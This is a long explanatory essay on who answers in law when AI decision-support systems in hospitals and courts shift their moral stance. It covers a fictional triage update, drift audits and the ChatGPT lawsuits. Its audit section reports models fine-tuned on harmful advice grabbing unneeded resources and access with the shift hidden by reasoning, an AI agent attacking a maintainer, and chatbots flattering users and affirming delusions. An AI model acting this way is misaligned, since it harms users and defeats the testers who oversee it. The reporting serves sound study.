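# Legal accountability for AI decision support in healthcare and criminal justice when the system's moral behaviour changes

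## How software comes to carry moral judgements, and who can be made to answer for them

A decision-support system is software that contributes a score, ranking or recommendation to a decision about a person, whether or not a human formally makes that decision. Hospitals use such systems to find the patients who need attention first. Insurers use them to estimate how long a patient will need care, police forces to rate how dangerous a violent partner is, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Developers build most of these systems by collecting records of past cases, choosing an outcome that the records contain, and fitting a statistical model that estimates this outcome for a new person. Some newer systems use large language models, which generate text, to give advice in sentences.

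Much of the work of building decision-support software is technical, but someone also has to choose what the software estimates, how high the estimate must be before anyone acts on it, and which kind of mistake to avoid even if that means more of the other kind. These are moral choices, and together they give a system a moral stance, which is a measurable tendency to weigh harms, persons and rules in a certain way. The term does not imply that software has beliefs. A system's stance can change after a hospital or court has begun to rely on it, and the people using the system may not notice.

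If the changed system then contributes to a death or a wrongful detention, the question is who must account for it. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses the scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or regulator, that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences.

### Target, threshold and error

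In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial algorithm of a kind that US health systems use to pick patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted what a patient would cost, which health systems already record and which is usually higher for sicker people. But at any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients have better access to care and seek treatment more often, so they cost more than equally sick patients from racial minorities. Removing the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

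Nobody needed to intend this bias. The algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The moral judgement lay in the choice to predict cost instead of illness. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the finding concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and reports that Obermeyer's group later built a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate.

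The threshold carries a judgement too, and simple arithmetic brings it out. Suppose a false alarm does an amount of harm A, and a missed case does an amount M. For a patient whose chance of serious illness is p, treating her as urgent does expected harm (1 − p) × A, and leaving her in the queue does expected harm p × M. Treating her as urgent is better when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to p > A / (A + M). A hospital that sets its threshold at 20% has therefore decided, whether or not anyone there put it this way, that one missed case is as bad as four false alarms. (If a programme has a fixed number of places, the budget sets the cut-off, and the judgement moves to whoever set the budget.)

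Developers sometimes openly trade one kind of error for another. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a program, meant for regions without a senior pathologist, that looks for lung cancer in microscope images of biopsies. Its makers designed it to miss a cancer very rarely, and accepted more false alarms as a result. Healthy people who are told they have cancer suffer financially and in other ways, but the makers judged this the less dangerous mistake.

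The same structure appears in criminal courts, for example in a score that a judge consults before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. Its developers want to predict crime, but their records hold arrests, and police make more arrests where they patrol more. Two people who behave identically can therefore get different scores, for much the same reason that two equally sick patients did. The threshold is harder to defend here than in medicine. A false alarm means jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and a missed case means releasing someone who goes on to hurt somebody. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. He was writing about punishment, but a judge who applied his ratio to pretrial detention would set the threshold at 10/11, or about 91%, whereas a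 judge who detains at 50% treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

The court also gets lopsided feedback, because it hears about released defendants who commit crimes but never learns what detained defendants would have done. The long dispute over a score called COMPAS is about how such errors fall on Black and white defendants.

### Four ways a stance can shift

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, traces an AI system's output to human choices at five layers: the objective developers set, the training, the deployment (including instructions, safeguards and audience), the user's input, and the monitoring afterwards. Hilbert aims to apportion liability and does not measure changes over time, but the layers help sort the ways a system's stance shifts.

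The provider, the organisation that develops the system and markets it under its own name, can issue an update. It may have retrained the model on newer data, changed the objective, or hired different people to rate the model's answers. Providers often build their products on another company's model, and an update to that model can change the product even if the provider's own code stays the same. Auditors have measured marked changes within weeks in models that kept the same name.

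The deployer, meaning the hospital, insurer, police force or court that uses the system, can fine-tune it, which means training it further on the deployer's own records, including its past decisions. If a hospital's doctors admitted fewer patients from nursing homes than they should have, a model trained on their decisions will tend to do the same.

Someone can change a system's prompt or settings without changing the model. Systems that run on language models usually have a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every query, and adding one sentence to it about avoiding unnecessary admissions may change much of the advice. The equivalent change for an ordinary risk score is moving the threshold. Raising it from 20% to 30% lowers the implied weight of a missed case from four false alarms to about two and a third.

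Finally, the population or the use can change while the software stays the same. A new housing estate brings younger patients to the hospital, or a court starts to use a bail score for sentencing. Suppose that 20% of patients who score 20% used to turn out seriously ill, and now only 10% do. If the hospital keeps 20% as its threshold for acting, it has unknowingly begun to treat a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm. In systems that keep learning while in use, the new population also changes the model. Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, observes that testers can establish a learned function's behaviour as long as it stays fixed, but that once it learns in use, its behaviour depends on data that neither designers nor users can predict or control.

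Any of these changes is a shift, usually called drift when nobody intended or announced it. The difference matters in law because it is easier to blame someone for a change they decided on than for one they failed to notice.

### The triage assistant: an invented example

In an invented case, a hospital in an EU country buys a triage assistant that ranks the patients in its emergency department by how soon a doctor should see them. The case involves five parties. The provider built the assistant and sells it. The supplier is another company, whose language model the assistant runs on. The hospital is the deployer. A nurse reads the ranking, may change it, and calls people in. The fifth party is the patient waiting to be seen.

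In month six the provider issues an update. The assistant's accuracy, measured as the share of patients it puts in the category that senior doctors later judge correct, stays at 91%. But the new version gives more weight to expected years of life. Patients over 80 now wait 20 minutes longer on average, and one of them dies.

Accuracy can stay the same while the stance changes, because it measures how many errors the assistant makes, regardless of which patients they affect. Suppose the assistant is 91% accurate and sees 1,000 patients, 100 of them over 80. It makes 90 errors. Before the update, 9 of these might concern the patients over 80 and 81 everyone else, an error rate of 9% in both groups. After it, the split might be 25 and 65. The total is still 90, but the error rate has risen to 25% for the older patients and fallen to about 7% for everyone else.

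Health economists routinely count expected years of life when they compare treatments, and a hospital could adopt the same measure for triage after an open debate. In the example, nobody at the hospital had that debate. Twenty minutes is an average over all patients past 80, so it is unclear how long the patient who died would have waited under the old version, or whether she would have lived.

### The legal routes

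The software cannot be a defendant. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, treats AI like any other object that can do harm, so liability falls on owners, manufacturers or users, much as a dog's owner is liable for a bite. Most claims over decision-support systems take one of five routes.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and caused the harm by breaching it, and that harm of this kind was foreseeable. Foreseeability is harder to show when a system learns its behaviour. According to Asaro, courts look to what the manufacturer knew, what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and what standard industry practice would have revealed. Scherer (2016) warns in *Who's to Blame (Part 4)*, a piece on autonomous weapons, that a court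 might treat what a system learns after release as a "superseding cause", an intervening event that frees the designers from liability even though their work was a factual cause of the harm. Employers are also liable for the negligence of employees doing their job, so a claim against the nurse would in practice usually be a claim against the hospital.

Under strict product liability, a claimant harmed by a defective product must prove the defect and that it caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The law is stricter still for some dangers. The keeper of a tiger is liable for any harm it does if it escapes, and some writers have proposed sorting advanced AI into wild and domesticated kinds. Asaro asks how anyone would establish that a system is domesticated "and stays that way". The triage assistant would have counted as domesticated until month six. Asaro also expects strict liability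 to slow the adoption of useful systems, because those who bear it face a large and uncertain risk.

Contract law enforces what the parties promised each other. The hospital can sue the provider if the assistant falls short of the specification, but it has little to sue on if the specification mentions only accuracy and accuracy has held at 91%. The patient usually has no contract with the provider. The contract does settle who ultimately bears the loss, for instance through a clause requiring the provider to reimburse the hospital for damages.

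Under constitutional and administrative law, a defendant or patient can argue that a public body decided unfairly, gave no proper reasons or kept its method secret. Courts usually respond by ordering disclosure or a fresh decision, and less often by awarding money. Ulgen, in *A 'Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach' to Legal Responsibility for AI*, cites two English rulings. In 2018 the High Court held that the Lord Chancellor had acted unlawfully by not disclosing a legal aid "calculator". In 2008 the Court of Appeal held that fairness required NICE, the body that judges whether medicines are worth their price, to disclose the economic model it had used on a drug. In both cases disclosure helped because the method stayed the same. It is less useful when a model changes every month, because the details disclosed describe an earlier version.

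Some regulation requires testing, documentation, human supervision and monitoring in use as conditions for selling or using a system, whether or not it has harmed anyone. The EU's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical software do this. Ulgen calls such duties "prospective responsibility" and considers them more promising than looking back for a culprit. Claims over past harm are still necessary, because a fine paid to a regulator does not compensate a dead patient's family.

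### The responsibility gap

Matthias thinks that with learning machines it can be impossible in principle to find someone responsible. On his account, a person is justly responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine gives the operator this control by specifying what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual therefore accepts responsibility for the result, but if the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded.

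Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that adapt to the traffic and one day leave an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no command that caused the delay, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the lifts had changed their own parameters in use. Better engineering would not have prevented the mistake, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to improve. So nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. Society can stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or it can face what he calls a responsibility gap.

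Philosophers have debated this for two decades. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts them into fatalists, who hold that nothing can close the gap, and deflationists, who hold that existing institutions can absorb the uncertainty, with various constructive proposals in between. Matthias's argument has a weak spot when applied to decision support, and he touches on it in a footnote. He grants that engineers can predict a learning system's behaviour statistically, but dismisses this because it doesn't guarantee against a particular error. In practice, liability seldom depends on such a guarantee. A surgeon cannot say which patient will get an infection, but she must still wash her hands. Likewise, nobody could have foreseen that a particular patient would die in a queue, but anyone could foresee that a new ranking would make some people wait longer. Matthias's own example of a biopsy program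 also fits his argument badly, because its false alarms follow from a trade-off that its makers chose knowingly, and people can clearly answer for a deliberate trade-off.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, disputes the premise that responsibility requires control at the moment of harm. It compares the user of an autonomous system to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control when she crashed, but she is responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive. The chapter concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences, so the disagreement is over how precisely one must foresee them. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, the hospital and the provider are in the driver's position.

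Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering delegation. In one of her examples, a care home's lifting robot adapts to each resident's preferences and wrenches a man's shoulders because of an odd combination of those preferences and the noise of a lawnmower. She attributes the harm to everyone who took part in the decision to delegate, both the staff and the people who designed and approved the robot. She treats blame as a separate question. They deserve it if they were negligent, if they weighed only the severity and likelihood of the risk and left out moral values, or if the purpose did not justify imposing the risk. A provider that checked an update only for accuracy could be open to blame under that test.

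Another reply is that people could have monitored the system. Matthias anticipates this, arguing that supervision is impossible where the machine works too fast or knows more than its operator, and pointless to demand where the machine is used because no expert is available. His argument holds for single decisions but is much less convincing for decisions in bulk, because a hospital that cannot second-guess each ranking can still compare waiting times by age group every week. Someone has to choose which groups to compare, though, and a hospital that compared waiting times by sex but not by age would have missed the shift in month six. Hilbert treats oversight after release as a continuing duty, and lists harms that surface only after deployment as one of four gaps in existing law.

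The last reply, from Kiener's *AI and Responsibility*, doesn't depend on blame. Kiener borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams the case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should punish the driver, but the parents may demand that he explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it, and he would wrong them if he shrugged the death off as bad luck. Kiener concludes that a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she was not at fault. By this test, many people must answer for an accident with an AI system, from engineers and testers to interface designers, and the difficulty is that there are so many of them. Kiener distinguishes this idea from strict liability, under which a person pays however careful she was, because someone who must answer can still escape blame by showing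 due care. Matthias makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is by treating moral and legal responsibility together for most of his paper. Legislators can order compensation without finding anyone at fault, and Matthias himself mentions that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

Nguyen and colleagues are less hopeful. They hold that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable whatever anyone does, and they drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to write 20 questions for detecting these arrangements. They tested the questions on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One instance of it had attacked a volunteer software maintainer who rejected its code, and its operator could not be identified. They found 17 of the 20 conditions in that case. A hospital's triage assistant is an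 easier case, since its provider and deployer can be identified and are usually insured. Some of the conditions would still be present, such as responsibility spread over many contributors and oversight that weakens with time. Whether people harmed by decision support go uncompensated therefore seems to be a choice for legislators. There can be a real gap in blame, but only where nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm.

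### The nearest human

Even when several parties could be held responsible, the blame may fall on the wrong one. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency cooling pumps and made a partial meltdown worse. Newspapers reported human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generators, and the operators had to infer it from a misleading tank reading.

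The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, shows how the rules themselves can shift blame onto a human operator. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, although research has found that people handle such handovers badly. Any failure after the handover therefore counts as the pilot's. Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had misclassified the woman, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off, but within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors later decided that Uber bore no criminal liability, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

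Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly American ones, not legal liability, but medicine has at least a legal parallel. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier legal scholarship to describe a "double bind" in US malpractice law, in which physicians bear responsibility both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful advice.

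Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and lawsuits and press coverage focused on the machine and its maker. Elish points to two differences from cases where operators were blamed. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault, and the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong was their patients' complaints of pain. The triage nurse is somewhere in between. She can override the ranking, and she can see an old woman getting worse in the waiting room. She cannot see that the weights changed in month six, and the only figure anyone would have shown her is still 91%. Meaningful human oversight requires a real ability to understand, question and override a system's output, and she can only override it.

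## Audits that found the same AI model behaving differently weeks later

The triage assistant and the update that changed its ranking in month six are fictional. Real shifts are easiest to find in language models, because outsiders can ask a model the same questions in June and again in August, which they can rarely do with a hospital's risk score. Researchers have found some large changes this way, but not all of the changes are in the model's stance. In the most detailed study, a model began to react differently to the layout of a question and to refuse some questions it had answered before, with no sign that its underlying stance had changed.

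### A reversal between August and October

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how OpenAI's ChatGPT responds to people who seem to be losing touch with reality. They took fourteen opening messages from the SpiralBench test, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur, and had another company's model, Kimi K2, play the user for 20 turns. They ran each opening on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the public chat interface and the API, which other software uses to query the models. This produced 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. Two research assistants graded each reply on four helpful behaviours, such as contradicting the user or suggesting outside help, and four harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. How a chatbot balances agreeing with these users against protecting them is part of its moral stance.

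In mid-August 2025, shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT-5, SpiralBench's developer tested the new model through its API. Across fourteen conversation openings, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour about tenfold. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test with the same openings, API and model name, and found that helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar margin.

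Different people ran the two tests, but a difference in procedure probably doesn't explain the result, because both tests also covered ChatGPT-4o, which behaved about the same in August as in October. The grading is a bigger weakness, because the comparison uses only scores from OpenAI's own GPT-5. On the October conversations, GPT-5 agreed with each research assistant more closely than the assistants agreed with each other, but the assistants' scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41. The sample of fourteen conversations with an artificial user is also small, although a change this large is unlikely to be chance.

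The model was called "gpt-5-chat-latest", a name the provider can point at an updated version, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Still, a company that had built a counselling product on this API in August would have been selling a different product in October. The October version was better by the team's measure, but an update can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering.

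The model's behaviour varied by channel as well as by date. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, and suggested outside help only about one-fortieth as often, although OpenAI offers the API version for evaluating the chat model. An auditor who tests the API may therefore misjudge the system the public uses. Averages can also hide differences in timing. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but ChatGPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while ChatGPT-5 did so increasingly as the user's state worsened.

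### What moved under an unchanged name

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on twenty moral dilemmas, using ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations that differ mainly in how much the model reasons before it answers. Each dilemma is a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping the rule, on topics such as sacrificing one person for others, redistribution and assisted dying.

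Huang measures a model's stance by asking it, in 24 different wordings, to rate how acceptable it is to break the rule and to keep it. Huang then converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts the rating for keeping the rule from the rating for breaking it. A model that rates breaking the rule at 0.7 and keeping it at 0.4 has a stance of +0.3. Stances range from −1, for a model that always sides with the rule, to +1.

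Most audits ask a yes-or-no question, which is less reliable than it looks because a model may favour one answer word however the question is phrased. A model with a settled view should answer "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" in opposite ways. Suppose a model endorses sacrifice for the greater good in 20% of runs when that takes a "yes" (p₁) and in 90% of runs when that takes a "no" (p₂). Huang estimates the model's stance as p₁ + p₂ − 1, which is +0.1 here, and the effect of the answer word as p₁ − p₂, which is −0.7 and would be zero if the word made no difference. This model is nearly neutral about the dilemma but strongly inclined to say no. An auditor who asked only the first question would report that it rejects sacrifice for the greater good, and one who asked only the second would report the opposite. These figures are invented, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning off had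 a word effect of −0.70, and the order in which the two answers appeared added another −0.21.

Separating these effects let Huang see what changed in Claude Sonnet 4.6 between June and August 2026. On 768 matched trials under one model name, with reasoning off, the effect of the printed order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091. The effect of swapping "approve" for "oppose" was −0.273 in both months. In August, the model refused two dilemmas about veterinary medicine that it had answered in June. When Huang requested a low level of reasoning, the model reasoned in 59% of the June runs and none of the August runs.

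Anthropic states in its documentation that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID", but it allows for "minor differences" caused by the software around the model, such as safety filters and the system that routes requests. Huang suspects this software caused the change, but could not identify the mechanism and found no notice of it. The halving comes from only 11 matched groups of trials, though two larger comparisons showed reductions of 41% to 48%.

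None of these figures measures moral stance. Huang did measure stance on three other models by repeating the same prompts weeks apart, and it hardly changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. The average stance of each changed by less than 0.01. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna changed about one answer in seven within two weeks, but its average stance moved by only 0.001. Huang's data therefore show that a model's surface behaviour and refusals can drift under a supposedly fixed name, but they include no example of its moral stance drifting. The reversal that Kirgis and colleagues measured is better evidence of a changed stance, but it concerns a name that OpenAI was free to reassign.

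A surface change can still alter what happens to people. If a product always lists "discharge" above "admit", a change in how that order influences the model also changes its advice, mainly in close cases. Huang found that these effects are largest when a model is nearly undecided.

The amount of reasoning can matter even more. On one version of a medical dilemma, GPT-5.4 mini's stance was −0.28 without reasoning and +0.66 with a lot of it, so it sided with the rule in one setting and against it in the other. An unannounced cut in reasoning, like the one in Sonnet 4.6, could shift such a model's stance, although Huang did not observe this.

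### New versions and extra training

Users of open models can download the files and keep their own copy, so the model cannot change without their knowledge. But developers release new versions, and buyers may assume that one version's safety score applies to the next. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *The Moving Target* on twelve models, three successive versions each from the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. They used five sets of 200 questions on truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and refusals, and asked each question in three ways.

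Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one version to the next. Even identical models would show some change, because each score comes from a limited sample. To estimate how much, Fan and colleagues pooled each model family's results and simulated versions that all shared the pooled score. The simulated versions differed by 2.2 points on average, so the observed changes were 3.6 times as large. Nearly half of the observed changes were for the worse. Qwen's truthfulness score rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%.

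The audited versions were announced releases that often differed in size and training data, so differences in behaviour were to be expected. The models are small, most of the question sets are adapted from the standard tests, and none contains moral dilemmas. The results are still a reason not to quote an old score for a new version. *The Moving Target* recommends attaching each score to one version and one date, and testing again after any substantial release.

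Deployers can also change a model themselves by fine-tuning it. Kaplan did this deliberately, mainly with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason step by step before it answers. The training data contained 6,000 medical questions, with a varying share of subtly harmful answers among the correct ones. Kaplan then asked the model 240 new medical questions and tested whether it would turn down chances to gain resources or access that its task did not require. The table gives the results with reasoning on and off. The self-interest figures give the percentage-point change in how often the model gave the acceptable answer, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

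| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Self-interest test, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest test, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, the model with reasoning on is indistinguishable from one trained on good advice. With reasoning off, the same model gives harmful answers to 42% of the medical questions. Measurements of its internal activity are consistent with those harmful answers, having moved about 71% of the way to those of the model trained only on harmful advice.

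A little reasoning before answering masked most of the shift. In a separate run at the 75% level, the score on the self-interest test dropped 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. Kaplan found bad reasoning followed by a good answer in under 2% of replies, so the model was not reasoning its way to a bad answer and then concealing it. The shift was smaller with reasoning possibly because the training examples contained none, so they mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly.

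Operators often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save time and money. If a hospital approved a fine-tuned model with reasoning on and later turned reasoning off to speed up the queue, it could reveal a shift in the model's behaviour that its tests had missed. A provider that runs the model may make this change without the hospital choosing it, as the disappearance of low-effort reasoning in Sonnet 4.6 suggests.

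No hospital would train a model on data that is three-quarters harmful, and Kaplan tested only two small models. The more worrying result for ordinary deployers is that training on correct medical advice alone made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, by 19 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan calls this result exploratory because the study had not planned the comparison.

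### Who should get the treatment

A change of model or version matters more because models differ on medical questions to begin with. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models and people to choose which of two patients should receive the one available kidney. When the patients differed only in age or drinking habits, most models chose as most people did, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Models and people diverged when the younger patient was the heavier drinker. People generally put age first but made exceptions, for instance when the younger patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. A hospital that switched between Llama and either DeepSeek model would therefore change who gets the kidney whenever a young heavy drinker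 and an older light drinker both need it.

On choices that divide people, the models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more weight to time already spent waiting. The update to the triage assistant made the same kind of change. The models' choices were also far more uniform. About 17% of human choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's, and the models seldom chose to flip a coin.

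*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compared how people and AI models choose between treating a patient with no harmful habits and one whose drinking, smoking, drug use or diet may have caused the illness. People and models gave almost the same ratings of the second patient's responsibility for the behaviour, averaging 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. Most people then gave the treatment to the less culpable patient, but the models overwhelmingly chose to decide at random and called it unfair to allocate treatment by behaviour. If anything, longer reasoning widened the gap.

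It is unclear why models seldom flipped a coin in one study but routinely did so in the other. The studies used different sets of models. The second study's vignettes also state outright that one patient loses the treatment because of a bad habit, which may prompt an objection that a bare list of attributes does not. A lawyer trying to prove that a model favours sober patients could cite one study, but the other could be used to contradict the claim.

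Departing from the majority is not a fault in itself, and many doctors would rather draw lots than punish a patient for smoking. The models also depart in different directions. In Huang's data, people had a stance of +0.57 on a dilemma about assisted suicide, Gemini 3 Flash +0.93, and GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning +0.02.

The setting described to a model can also affect its moral judgements. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, put 208 dilemmas about rare diseases to 11 models. All of them leaned towards justice, which they mostly treated as equal shares rather than priority for the sickest. They favoured justice most when a committee was deciding, and gave more weight to the patient's welfare or wishes when the decision lay with a doctor or the patient. The researchers identified the decision-maker from the finished vignettes, so the committee cases may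 differ in other ways. But if the effect is real, a hospital could change its system's stance by stating in the system prompt whom the system advises.

Fine-tuning also changed models' stances. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, and the models then chose the lighter drinker much more often, as those people had. The best model's accuracy in predicting the participants' further decisions rose from 58% to 77%. The models were worse at learning when people were undecided. When the models chose to flip a coin, it was mostly in cases where people had made a definite choice.

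### Telling a shift from noise

A regulator who suspects that a model's behaviour has shifted has to rule out two other explanations, chance and the wording of the test. Models give varying answers to the same prompt, so two tests of an unchanged model will differ. Kaplan measures this difference with a null test, in which the same model answers every question twice. Across 40 versions of the models, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the self-interest test, so a reported shift of 2 points on that test would not be evidence of a change. The difference looked statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, which is the number expected by chance at the usual 5% level.

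By Kaplan's rule, the smallest shift a test can reliably detect is 2.8 standard errors. Of this, 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the remaining 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real shift of that size. If a rate changes from p to q, and the tester has n independent cases before and n after, the standard error of the difference is √[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n].

In the triage example, the error rate for patients over 80 might rise from 9% to 25%, a shift of 16 points. With 100 such patients before the update and 100 after, the standard error is 5.2 points and the smallest detectable shift is about 14.5 points, so the hospital would probably notice. With 50 patients in each period, the smallest detectable shift rises to about 21 points, and the hospital would miss the change about two times in five. Detecting changes in rare harms takes far more data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing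 a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

Checking more groups of patients also brings more false alarms. A hospital that compares 20 groups every month at the 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm a month.

That calculation requires independent observations, and asking one question a thousand times gives a precise answer about only that question. Huang ran 1.35 million trials, but any one comparison uses at most 18 dilemmas, and the margins of error are based on the number of dilemmas. Kaplan likewise counts 30 questions, although each has six wordings. Most of the noise came from the models and little from the AI that scored them, so adding questions improves such a test more than using a better scorer.

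A provider may also say that it tested an update and found no change, but this means little unless the provider states how large a change the test could have missed. In Kaplan, the 75% model was within 3 points of the reference with reasoning on but 30 points worse with reasoning off, so a finding of no change holds only for the settings tested. It also holds only for the qualities tested. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's overall score across seven qualities did not change, although two of them had clearly shifted.

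Wording is harder to deal with, because there is no neutral way to ask a yes-or-no question. Two expert witnesses could test the same model honestly and reach opposite conclusions. Huang's elaborate design did not fully solve this. GPT-5.6 Luna's strong tendency to give the affirmative verdict shrank from +0.42 to +0.13 when Huang recast the whole question instead of swapping one verb. The more promising method drops the answer options. The model states its decision in its own words, and a second model records which course it chose. Two recording models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of answers, and the results closely matched those from the rating scale (a typical correlation of 0.87).

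### From an average to one patient

None of these seven studies followed a system at work in a hospital or a court. Kirgis and colleagues used a simulated user, four of the others used written dilemmas, and Fan's team and Kaplan tested small open models. A model may also behave differently when a question looks like a test. AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 for how test-like they were, although drift was no smaller on the most test-like ones. The studies show that the models used in products can shift, but they do not estimate how often a shift has changed a patient's care or a defendant's bail.

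Someone investigating a real death would want to test the old and new versions of the model on the patient's details. If the hospital runs an open model, it can keep the old file. If the provider runs the model, the old version may no longer exist, and Huang's results for Sonnet 4.6 suggest that even a version whose name hasn't changed may behave differently than it did when the patient died. A single rerun would prove little, since GPT-5.6 Luna changed one answer in seven on identical prompts, so the investigator would need many reruns or records made at the time. Huang advises researchers to log the date of every test and to repeat a fixed set of questions when comparing results from different dates, and a hospital could do the same.

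Error rates for a group can be evidence about one person. Suppose senior doctors agree that the assistant put the woman who died in the wrong category. The updated assistant makes 25 errors per 100 patients over 80, compared with 9 for the old version. If the update added errors and prevented none, it caused 16 of those 25, so there is a 64% chance that it caused this one. That might be enough in English and American civil courts, where a claimant must usually show that something is more likely than not. If the error rate had risen only from 9% to 17%, the chance would be 47%, and her family would probably lose on this evidence alone, even though the update had nearly doubled the errors. In either case, they would still have to show that she would have lived if a doctor had seen her sooner.

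## The lawsuits over ChatGPT's conduct with people in mental distress

In the triage example, the dead patient's family would struggle to find out what the old version of the assistant would have done. Families who blame OpenAI for a relative's death start with more evidence, because ChatGPT saves conversations and OpenAI publishes dated versions of the rules it wants its models to follow. OpenAI has also publicly explained an update that went wrong. It offers ChatGPT as a general chatbot, but people ask it for medical and personal advice, and several of the families claim that a change in ChatGPT's conduct was part of the wrong done to them. As far as public reports show, no court had decided by early December 2026 whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths, so the plaintiffs' accounts of individual users are still allegations.

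### OpenAI's written rules on suicide

TIME quotes an OpenAI guideline from July 2022, four months before ChatGPT launched, that called for a plain refusal, such as "I can't answer that", when a user raised self-harm. OpenAI reversed this in its *Model Spec* (2024), a rulebook for its models published on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. The model was now to give people a space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources, and it "should not change or quit the conversation". A separate rule stated that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". In the revision of 12 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) kept that ban word for word and strengthened the instruction not to change or quit the conversation from "should not" to "should never". The revision's examples of bad replies to a suicidal user include one that tries to move on to another topic.

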